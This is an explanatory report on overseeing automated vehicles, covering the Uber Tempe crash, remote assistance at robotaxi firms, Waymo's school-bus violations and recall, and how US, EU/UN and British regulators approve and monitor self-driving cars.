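By a rough calculation, the SUV was about 73 feet from the woman when the pause began, and needed about 68 feet to stop under full braking. If it had braked fully from that moment, and the brakes had taken a fifth of a second to grip, it would have hit her at about 14 mph instead of 39. Removing the pause alone would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, because Uber also limited how quickly braking force could build up.

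The SUV also had Volvo's own emergency braking system, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The braking system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The NTSB calculates that she could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve.

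### Blaming the operator or redesigning the job

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the SUV was moving on public roads, including once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch where the crash later happened. Uber prohibited phone use, so she seriously breached her duties. If her conduct explains the crash, the remedies are to dismiss her, train others better and perhaps prosecute. Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

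Uber already had evidence that the problem went beyond one person. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Managers usually checked the in-car video only after somebody reported a colleague, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash. About five months earlier, Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one to put more cars on the road. The remaining operator had to both watch the road and note unusual events on a tablet.

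Uber had no safety division, and Arizona did little to make up for that. An order of 1 March 2018 required companies testing with nobody in the car to submit a written statement about safety and legal compliance. Uber was exempt because it had an operator on board. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Arizona officials told investigators that they had collected no information from companies to monitor the safety of their operations. The state was also relying on the operator, but it didn't check how Uber supervised her.

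If the supervision was badly designed, a more conscientious replacement is not enough. Uber's changes after the crash addressed the design:

- It restored the second crew member and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift.
- It installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.
- It kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second pause and let its own software brake hard to soften a collision.
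- It lowered the maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph.

Dismissing the operator would have dealt with only one of the 254 operators at the Tempe site, while the design changes protected people from lapses by any of Uber's test drivers.

### Remote assistance in 2025 and 2026

Much of what the public knows about remote assistance comes from an inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven autonomous vehicle developers in February 2026. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from his office, summarises their replies. All seven refused to disclose how often remote staff help their vehicles.

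Waymo's *Advice not control* reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. China's regulators long required roughly one for every three cars but have since loosened that rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*.

Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo's fleet made about 400,000 paid trips a week. Even if the assistants never paused between requests, they could spend an average of only 106 seconds on each trip. They therefore can't be driving the cars continuously, but the calculation doesn't show what share of trips need help.

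An average also hides surges in demand. Waymo said that when a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, a spike in requests delayed some answers and added to congestion. Companies can prepare for such surges. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told the senator that it monitors how busy its assistants are and will make fewer cars available if necessary.

Companies also give their remote staff different powers. Aurora (2026), which develops driverless lorries, lets its staff give only information and advice. If nobody answers, the lorry is supposed to pull over safely by itself. Waymo had a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had used it only in training. According to Tesla's letter, its staff can, as a last resort, take direct control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph.

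Signal delays vary as well. These are the one-way figures that the companies gave the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, in milliseconds.

| Company | Average delay | Worst delay |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 (median) | Not given |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 (median) | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 | Not given |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 back to it | Not given |
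| Zoox | Not given | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote *driving* dangerous. For remote advice, the assistant's thinking time matters more than the network delay. Waymo says an answer takes seconds, and a car at 25 mph travels 56 metres in five seconds. A network delay of a quarter of a second adds less than three metres. Remote advice is too slow to prevent an imminent collision, and Waymo says it doesn't expect its assistants to do so.

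### When the remote human is wrong

A school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children on 12 January 2026, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo taxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt.

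The taxi had correctly waited for the bus until a human assistant advised it. Markey's staff ask whether the assistant lacked an American driving licence or received delayed pictures. A licence problem seems unlikely, because the Waymo staff with only foreign licences work in the Philippines. A short delay also seems unlikely to explain the error, because the bus and the taxi had both been standing still and the bus's stop arms were still out when the taxi moved off.

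Investigators have not yet determined the cause, but the same two kinds of remedy are available. Waymo told the senator that it immediately decertifies assistants who make mistakes and retrains them before they return. That may correct a careless assistant, but it would not help if the picture was unclear or the yes-or-no format encouraged a hasty answer. Waymo also judges its assistants on handling time as well as correctness, which could encourage haste. A redesign might prevent the car from moving while its own cameras still show a stop arm. The wider problem also involves software. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that NHTSA began investigating in November 2026 whether Waymo's earlier fix had worked.

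Direct remote control has also gone wrong. A Tesla remote operator steered a Model Y into a tree stump, causing no major damage, according to *Crash mit Teslas Robotaxi* (2026), a German news report. It was the first crash Tesla attributed to a remote operator in its reports to NHTSA. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, also notes that the crash is classed in the filing as a remote operator collision.

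### Should every system have a human who can intervene?

Supporters of such a requirement can point out that designers never foresee everything. Uber's software could not anticipate people crossing mid-block, so its operators probably prevented some collisions. In an earlier incident, an oncoming vehicle entered an Uber car's lane, and the operator took control to avoid it but hit a parked car instead. People and software also tend to make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. In a letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey calls remote assistants an "important redundancy mechanism" but warns that they can introduce new risks.

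Critics reply that a nominal human supervisor can make everyone else less careful. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people often cannot provide the required oversight, and that the policies give governments false confidence in flawed software. The Tempe crash fits this argument well. Uber's engineers accepted a one-second pause in braking and Arizona asked for less paperwork, both because an operator was there.

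In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the company and its technology. The comparison is strongest when the operator could not have prevented the harm. The Tempe operator could have prevented it, so she bears some responsibility, but she did not control the disabled emergency braking, the missing alert or the decision to leave her alone in the car.

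Neither side's evidence is conclusive for every system. Critics have shown that merely requiring a human supervisor achieves little, but removing the Tempe operator without changing the software would have left nobody to brake. A legal requirement is more useful if it specifies what the supervisor must be able to do and obliges the company to show that ordinary staff can do it during a normal shift.

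### Conditions for reducing risk

A supervisor reduces risk only if they prevent more harm than they cause. In an invented example, a fleet's cars stop 1,000 times for school buses that are loading, because the software isn't sure that they are. The software's best guess would be wrong 20 times and a remote assistant's answer 10 times, so obeying the assistant cuts illegal passes from 20 to 10. If engineers then improve the software until it is wrong only 5 times, obeying the same assistant raises illegal passes from 5 to 10.

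The company could instead let a car move only when the software and the assistant both judge that the way is clear. If their mistakes are independent, a car would pass a loading bus about once in 5,000 stops, even with the original software. But low sun could mislead both, because they use the same cameras, and cars would sometimes wait unnecessarily. The rule would still let the assistant hold a car back, and a single wrong judgment would not be enough to move the car.

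Supervisors need enough time to respond, so the car should already be in a safe state when it asks for help and should stay safe if nobody answers. A driver who must react within two seconds can add a layer of protection, but the company shouldn't switch off automatic braking because that driver is there. Somebody must also check that supervisors are paying attention and have a manageable workload, and managers must have the authority to withdraw cars when either condition isn't met.

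Companies could measure much of this by occasionally sending remote assistants test requests that have known answers and aren't connected to any real car. Airports do something similar with baggage screeners, whose X-ray machines sometimes insert an image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag. The tests would also give assistants practice with rare events, and a regulator could ask what share of the tests they got wrong.

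## How do regulators decide whether an automated vehicle may be used?

A regulator can ask how often a company's remote assistants make mistakes only if the law gives it an opportunity. In Europe and Britain, that opportunity comes before a driverless car enters service, while in the United States it mostly comes afterwards.

Suppose a company has built a level 4 taxi and wants to carry passengers in California, Germany and England. The taxi still has a steering wheel and pedals, although nobody will use them in service. A year after launch, the company retrains the software that detects pedestrians.

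| Question | United States | Germany, under UN and EU rules | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the car may drive itself? | The manufacturer, then the state | An approval authority, then the regional government | The transport secretary |
| What must the company show about its driving? | Nothing federally, and different things in different states | An audited safety management system, a safety argument and test results | Much the same, plus that the car can drive safely and legally |
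| Who answers for a crash? | Whoever is liable under state law | The car's keeper first, perhaps the manufacturer later | An insurer first, while a named company answers for the driving |
| Who checks the retrained software before use? | No federal official | The authority, if the change affects what it approved | Not yet settled |
| Position in December 2026 | In force | EU rules in force for small fleets, new UN rules not yet in force | Act passed, authorisation expected in 2027 |

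### The United States: the manufacturer certifies

In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that a new car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection. No federal official approves the car. NHTSA can later buy cars and test them, and can order a recall if a model doesn't meet a standard or has a safety defect.

None of these standards covers how well a car drives itself, so the company can certify its taxi on the same evidence as an ordinary car, without mentioning the pedestrian detector. *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, from the law firm Sidley, calls standards for self-driving performance "a longer-term prospect".

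A company that removes a car's steering wheel and pedals faces much closer federal scrutiny, because the car then breaks standards written for human drivers. The company must apply for an exemption, usually by arguing that the car is at least as safe as one that complies. Federal law limits most such exemptions to 2,500 vehicles a year.

NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency used to set conditions that applied for a vehicle's whole life. It now issues an "operational authorization" that it can revise, so a company might start with slow trips in one district and ask for more later. The authorization closely resembles a driving permit, but it is triggered by a missing brake pedal, which has little to do with whether the software can detect pedestrians.

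NHTSA is also reducing the need for exemptions. In 2026 it proposed to stop applying its rules on windscreen wipers, defrosters and gear displays to cars without manual controls, and to drop the requirement for a brake pedal. Each change makes sense on its own, because a car with no driver doesn't need a windscreen that a driver can see through. But once a car needs no exemption, the agency loses its main opportunity to examine in advance how the car drives.

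States fill some of the gap because they control who may drive on their roads. California requires separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without a driver, and public use. A second state agency must also approve paid rides. In 2018, Arizona required only a written statement. Because the rules differ, a company that is refused permission in one state can start in another.

If the taxi hits a pedestrian, state law determines who pays, and the victim would probably sue the company for negligence or for selling a defective product. Federal certification is not a complete defence, because Congress provided that meeting a safety standard does not remove liability under common law.

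Once its driverless taxis are in service, a company can send a retrained detector to all of them overnight without asking NHTSA, but it must recall the cars if the new version turns out to have a safety defect. California's permit limits the taxis to an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which they may drive themselves. The company needs the state's agreement to enlarge that domain, but not necessarily to change how the cars recognise people within it.

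### What Washington has proposed

In March 2026, NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in July that the agency wants to identify "behavioral competencies", the things a car must be able to do in traffic, and a test for each (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). Morrison hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The official agenda entry, which Sidley quotes, lists the work as at the "pre-rule stage", so NHTSA has not yet proposed any tests and will first ask for comments.

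Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary national programme, in June. Independent assessors would have reviewed participating companies' safety cases. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance. Possible chapters include safety cases and remote assistance, and the public can comment until July 2027, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

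Some members of Congress want to go further. As introduced in early 2026, the SELF DRIVE Act would require developers to have a safety case, which would give the federal government a reason to look at the taxi's driving. The bill would also raise the limit on exemptions from 2,500 vehicles a year to 90,000. It would stop states from setting their own rules on how automated vehicles perform, which would end much of what California does now.

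### Germany: an authority approves the type

In Germany, a company needs approval before it can sell or register an automated taxi. A government authority examines the design, usually with help from a specialist testing firm, and approves it as a "type". The company may then sell any car of that type across the European Union.

The EU has had rules for approving driverless cars since 2022. The regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, meaning processes for finding, controlling and monitoring risks. Officials also check whether the manufacturer's safety concept deals with the relevant traffic scenarios, and manufacturers must report data from cars in use.

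These rules originally limited registrations to 1,500 per type per year across the Union. Under that limit, registering 3,067 cars, NHTSA's estimate of the fleet using the current generation of Waymo's system, would take until the third year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the limit in March only for cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h, so it still applies to automated taxis.

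A UN forum adopted broader rules on 24 June 2026, in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. The other version, a global technical regulation, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

Neither version binds the company yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an expected start date about a month away, but the formal notice for Regulation 185 gives a later one. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

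The American version must also be adopted into national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) states that each country is expected to start incorporating all or part of such a regulation, or to explain in writing why it can't. The United States voted in favour in June, but this did not change what a manufacturer must certify.

Under Regulation 185, auditors would examine the taxi company's safety management system. The company would have to submit a safety case and show that its simulator and track tests are credible, for example by comparing simulated pedestrians with real ones. Each car would need a data recorder, and the company would have to report serious incidents after launch. The rules rely on these requirements more than on strict pass/fail tests, according to an official session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

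The taxi must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", but the company has considerable freedom in how it shows this. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed clarification under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the idea, and no approach would be presumed better than another. One company might compare crash records while another simulates an attentive driver, and officials would have to judge whether both had met the same standard.

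After a type of automated taxi is approved, German law also requires a regional authority to approve the area where the taxi will operate, and a human "technical supervisor" must be able to switch it off remotely. If the taxi injures someone, its registered keeper is liable even without being at fault, and the keeper's insurer pays. Either may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, make this easier by treating software as a product.

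A separate UN regulation already covers software updates. It requires the company to have an approved process for deciding whether an update affects anything the authority approved. Correcting a spelling mistake on the passenger screen would not, but retraining the pedestrian detector probably would, and the authority would then have to extend its approval.

In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed auditing how companies manage AI, including how they retrain and test models. This could remove the need to re-approve each new model. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal would add organisational requirements to the existing rules. Passengers would get improvements sooner, but officials would be relying on the company's process to catch a model that had become worse at detecting children.

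### Britain: a named company answers for the driving

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, an automated taxi needs authorisation from the transport secretary as well as type approval, and it must pass a "self-driving test". This is a legal standard rather than a driving exam. The taxi must be designed to travel autonomously and be capable of doing so safely and legally.

The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, contains ten draft principles for deciding whether an automated vehicle may be used. For instance, the vehicle should adapt to road and weather conditions, respond to hazards "proactively" and avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. The last of these would count against a taxi that protected its passengers at the expense of pedestrians.

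The government decided against a numerical target because early fleets will be too small for companies to prove they have met one. Britain has about five road deaths per billion vehicle miles. By the rule of three used earlier for American fleets, a company would need about 600 million miles without a death to show that its vehicles had a lower death rate. A pilot with 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take 120 years to drive that far.

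Officials would look for behaviour they associate with careful driving. Britain's driving test agency and its vehicle approval agency have adapted the framework that driving examiners use. The Dutch authority is considering a similar benchmark for lane-keeping systems, based on a driver good enough to start training as an examiner. This is a sensible way to judge ordinary driving, but a short assessment will rarely include emergencies, such as a child running out from behind a van.

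Under another principle, statistics the company uses for comparisons with human drivers should reflect sober, attentive and law-abiding British drivers in similar places. Crash rates from Phoenix that include drunk drivers would not be enough. However, as Waymo has pointed out, nobody records how many miles attentive drivers drive, so the company would probably have to rely on a simulated driver.

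Some respondents to an earlier consultation thought "careful and competent" was too low a standard for machines. The government replied that nobody had defined a higher one, and that exceeding the UN standard would delay the cars and their benefits. The Act would allow a higher standard. The government's choice is reasonable if careful drivers are much safer than average, but without a measured crash rate, the government can't be sure how much safety it is requiring.

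If the taxi injures someone, an insurer compensates the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the taxi drives and must make sure it continues to pass the self-driving test. The entity commits a crime if it withholds certain safety information from the regulator or gives false information.

That continuing duty would cover the retrained detector, but the government has not yet consulted on the details of authorisation, including which updates would need fresh approval. The consultation on the principles closed in September. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation. An older law, from 2018, allowed ministers to list vehicles as automated, but as of June they had never listed one (Allchorne,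 Folan and McCabe, 2026). For now, the company can run only trials and pilots in England.

### When the human is still legally the driver

The company could avoid most of these procedures by putting a person in the driving seat and telling them to watch the road. The software would then count as driver assistance, even if it steered, braked and changed lanes exactly as before.

The UN approves assistance systems under a different regulation, number 171, which treats them as help for a human driver who is still responsible for the car (EUR-Lex). Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that BMW won approval under it for a car that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and uses eye tracking when changing lanes. The rules adopted in June 2026 do not cover assisted driving, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

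Britain's Act uses a similar definition. A car travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". California's definition of an autonomous vehicle also excludes systems that need a driver to monitor them. When Tesla began carrying passengers around San Francisco in 2025, it put a human driver in each car, so it did not need the permits that Waymo holds.

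Regulators need a clear rule because a police officer or an insurer has to know who was driving. A definition based on how attentive people tend to be would leave drivers unsure of their own duties. But the law holds the human fully responsible on the assumption that they can supervise the software, and they are less likely to supervise it well the better it drives.

Marketing makes this worse. In December 2025, California's motor vehicle department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla changed its marketing and avoided having its licence to sell cars in the state suspended. Britain's Act allows ministers to reserve certain terms for authorised vehicles, and Weightmans' *Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a consultation on which terms to protect. Better names help buyers understand their duties, but a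 driver who knows the rules can still stop paying attention.

NHTSA requires crash reports for level 2 driver-assistance systems as well as automated driving systems. Between June and the end of 2025, it received reports of 787 alleged crashes involving level 2 systems and 517 involving automated driving. These figures can't show which is safer because they don't include miles driven. But an agency that monitored only driverless cars would miss many of the reported crashes involving automation.

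A Level 3 system can hand control back to the person in the driver's seat during a journey. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation, pointed out that the new UN text does not clearly define when a system-requested handover begins. They proposed that an early warning to get ready should not count as the start. If a car crashes five seconds after that warning, the definition could affect whether the person in the driver's seat is to blame.

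### How aviation approves software

Aviation authorities have decades of experience approving software before use. They generally accept a standard called DO-178C, under which engineers write detailed requirements and trace each one to the code that fulfils it. The engineers also trace the code back to the requirements to find any code that no requirement calls for.

The most critical software has to pass an especially strict kind of test. Suppose an airliner should raise the spoilers on its wings after landing if the pilot has armed them *and* either the wheels are spinning *or* the landing gear is compressed. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests can show that each condition affects the result by itself:

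| Armed | Wheels spinning | Gear compressed | Spoilers rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

If a programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", the first and last tests would fail. Testing software against its requirements works well for conventional avionics because engineers can write down what the spoilers should do. It can't show that the requirements were right, a weakness that mattered in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

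Suppose the aircraft uses a neural network to find the runway in a camera picture. The program consists mostly of short loops that multiply and add numbers, and processing one picture can run every line. Engineers could therefore achieve full coverage with a single test and learn almost nothing. The network's ability to recognise a runway at dusk depends on millions of numbers set during training, none of which corresponds to a written requirement.

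The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach "learning assurance". In guidance from 2024, it asks developers to show that their training data represent the intended conditions, that the model works on data it hasn't seen, and that it still works after engineers install it on the aircraft's computer. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal guidance, which covers AI that assists people or works alongside them but leaves more autonomous systems for later.

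The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The agency plans to start with lower-risk uses and gain experience. It also warns against treating AI like a person, because people remain responsible for what it does.

Both aviation authorities are starting with functions that a trained pilot can ignore or override, while road regulators are being asked to approve learned software for vehicles with nobody on board to correct it. Aviation's methods for checking data and models could help road regulators, but its plans can't be used as they stand to approve a driverless taxi.

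### Tests, safety cases or the manufacturer's word?

Morrison wants objective tests so that a manufacturer can "know with certainty" whether its car complies. Such tests also treat every company alike, and outsiders can repeat them. American law makes them almost unavoidable, because a federal safety standard must be "stated in objective terms". A rule that cars must "drive carefully near schools" would probably fail that requirement. In 1972, a federal appeals court sent back a crash-protection rule because it did not specify the test dummy precisely enough to give repeatable results.

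But a company that knows the test can train its software to pass. An agency could make this harder by specifying ranges. For example, a child dummy could run out at any speed up to 8 mph while the car approaches at any speed up to 25 mph. Crash standards already use ranges. With learned software, though, passing at 4 mph and 6 mph does not guarantee a pass at 5 mph. A company that tried 300 random combinations without a failure could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all combinations would fail, which is useful but isn't the certainty Morrison promises.

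Someone also has to choose the test conditions. The EU's new rules for self-parking cars list eight places to put an obstacle, including behind a curve and at the bottom of a ramp. The obstacle represents the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies its size. If a car couldn't detect a crawling toddler, the manufacturer could specify an obstacle the size of a larger child. The authority sets the pass criteria and may ask for additional scenarios, so it can prevent this, but only if someone there notices the problem.

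A safety case can cover dangers that no standard test includes, and the company can fit it to its own design. It suits new technology that regulators don't yet know how to test. Its main weakness is that the company being judged writes it and may also propose how much risk is acceptable. In comments on draft rules, the European Transport Safety Council argued that regulators should set acceptable safety levels and leave manufacturers to show that they meet them.

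Officials also need enough expertise to find flaws in a safety case. Under the UN system, one weak authority could affect many countries, because the others accept its approvals. During drafting, Switzerland asked whether a provision on the competencies of approval authorities would also apply to countries that receive approved cars. Britain's representative replied that it would apply only to the authority granting approval.

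The reviewers' job is getting harder because some developers now use a single "end-to-end" model that goes directly from camera pictures to driving decisions. In October 2026, Japan told other UN members that such models make it difficult to see why a car acted as it did or to find the root cause of an accident. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) excluded end-to-end learning from its proposals for regulating automated driving because the approach raised too many unanswered questions.

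Self-certification is the fastest of the three because the company doesn't wait for government approval. The company also can't defend a design later by claiming that the government approved it. Self-certification works reasonably well for brakes, because NHTSA can buy a car and measure its stopping distance. No federal standard exists for automated driving, so the public currently learns nothing from a manufacturer's certification about how the car drives.

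The United States would struggle to combine its self-certification system with the UN's safety-case approach, because self-certification needs objective tests, whereas a capable and independent reader has to judge whether a safety case is convincing. Congress could solve this by requiring safety cases directly, as the SELF DRIVE Act would, but NHTSA would still need people who could review them critically.

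Tests and safety cases can cover each other's gaps. A standard test could measure how hard a car brakes once a child runs out from a queue of cars, as a child did in Santa Monica. Writing a test that covered every queue, school and time of day would be much harder, so the company should also have to explain in its safety case how the car chooses its speed before anyone appears.

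## How well does oversight work once automated vehicles are on the road?

An approval applies to the software that officials examined and the conditions its developer described, and both change. Waymo released new software for its driverless taxis on 20 August 2025, and by late September some of the taxis were driving past stopped school buses. An inspector who had watched the previous version wait for a hundred school buses could still have badly misjudged the new one.

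The surroundings also change as taxi services enter new cities and people learn how the cars behave. Burton and McDermid conclude that past accident figures are an unreliable guide to future risk, and that somebody outside the system has to look for hazards the system can't recognise.

### Monitoring at three layers

Burton and McDermid base their proposal on software that adapts itself while running. One part does the work while another watches it, estimates the current risk and makes adjustments. Their proposal would repeat this loop in the company and the government.

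| Layer | Who watches | What they might watch | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Monitoring software or a human supervisor | Failing sensors, or scenes unlike the training data | What the car does next |
| Operational | The developer and fleet operator | How often staff intervene, and whether the safety case's assumptions still hold | The software, the procedures, and where and when cars drive |
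| Regulatory | Government agencies | Gaps between predicted and actual risk, and the causes of accidents and near misses | Permits and rules |

In the technical loop, engineers would not need a monitor if they could list every condition in which the car should adapt, because they could build the right responses into the driving software. A monitor helps with conditions they did not foresee only if it uses a different model of the world from the driving software. Burton and McDermid doubt that a different model fully avoids the semantic gap, so they also want people to check whether the safety argument is still valid.

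Engineers prefer leading indicators, which are measurements that change before harm occurs. One example is how often an automated taxi moves off while a school bus's stop arm is still out, since most such moves hurt nobody, whereas the number of children hit beside school buses is a lagging indicator. Engineers often recognise a good leading indicator only after something has gone wrong. Leading indicators can also be hard to interpret. A rise in requests for remote help could mean that the roads have become harder or that an update has made the cars more cautious.

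### Waymo and the school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and to remain stopped. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why its taxis sometimes didn't. The taxis already had a feature for making way for buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software could classify a taxi waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the taxi would drive on.

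No part had failed, and the feature and the new prediction method each had a sensible purpose. The danger came from their interaction.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The August release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | A taxi slows to 5 mph for a bus, then passes it, in what Waymo later identifies as the first known case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an inquiry |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee approves an urgent software fix |
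| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix across the fleet |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a "recall query" into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo had the earliest evidence of the problem from its own monitoring, which picked up the 22 September case. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in the rate at which taxis passed school buses. That rate served as a leading indicator, roughly as Burton and McDermid intended. Waymo finished installing the fix 56 days after the first known case.

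School districts had separate evidence of the violations from cameras on their buses. Education Week (2026) reported that the districts in Austin and Atlanta passed incidents to the police, who cited the company. Los Angeles had no documented violations, but the taxis may have driven better there or fewer people may have been checking.

The federal regulator, NHTSA, knew the least. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened its inquiry, lists one incident from a media report and none reported by the manufacturer. A taxi in Atlanta stopped at a side street, then drove around the front of a bus and past children who were getting off. NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

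Engineers could probably have found the problem before release by using STPA. The method includes checking what happens if a command ends too soon, which would have led them to the case of a taxi that stops waiting while the stop arm is out. They could then have simulated a complete boarding with the new prediction method. The problem is easier to see in hindsight, since a change to prediction can affect many other features, but school buses are common in American traffic.

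### The request for a pause

Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its taxis off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. The district had documented 19 violations by then, about 1.5 a week, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. But Waymo did not finish installing the fix until 17 November, so those five don't show that the completed fix failed.

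Waymo refused, as School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported. The company believed the update had made its taxis better than human drivers at stopping for buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). If that was true, replacing taxi trips with human-driven ones would have made children less safe. But nobody outside the company had the data to check this, and the district was being asked to accept the risk in the meantime.

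Waymo was more cautious in 2026, when its taxis had trouble with motorway construction zones. It restricted motorway driving until it could find and address the causes, according to its recall report to NHTSA (2026). The permanent remedy was still in development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall. The restriction also disrupted service less than Austin's request would have, because the taxis could use other roads, whereas Austin's request would have taken them out of service for more than eight hours every school day. Avoiding known bus stops at those times might have been a narrower compromise.

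In an email of 24 November, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, also asked Waymo whether it had stopped or would stop driving at those times, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo decided on a recall eight days later.

Every affected car had been running the new software for more than three weeks when Waymo filed the recall, so the filing changed nothing on the road. It did record a defect, a remedy and a completion date that NHTSA could check later.

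### Did the fix work?

NHTSA's recall query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the software fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which adds that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

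The fix could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it, because the period after the fix was much longer. To use invented counts, 20 incidents might have happened in the nine weeks between mid-September and 17 November, and 40 in the 35 or so school weeks that followed. Two-thirds would then have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have halved, from about 2.2 to 1.1. If the taxis also met more buses as the service grew, the rate per bus encountered would have fallen even more.

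The early figures from Austin don't show whether the fix worked either. School Transportation News reported that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January, so it had risen by five in about five school weeks. At the earlier rate, one would expect a rise of seven or eight. Even if the fix had no effect, a rise of five or fewer would happen about a quarter of the time.

The later incidents may also have had other causes. The taxi that passed a bus in Austin on 12 January did so after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer, whereas the recall was about software that decided on its own to drive on. The fix could therefore have worked as described and still not have prevented this incident. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the district's count starts from the first week of classes in August. Any of those incidents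 that happened before the new release was in wide use probably had another cause too.

Waymo's reply is also incomplete. The company's first known case did not lead to a citation, so a lack of citations doesn't show that there were no violations. Schools close for the summer, so part of the period since March doesn't count.

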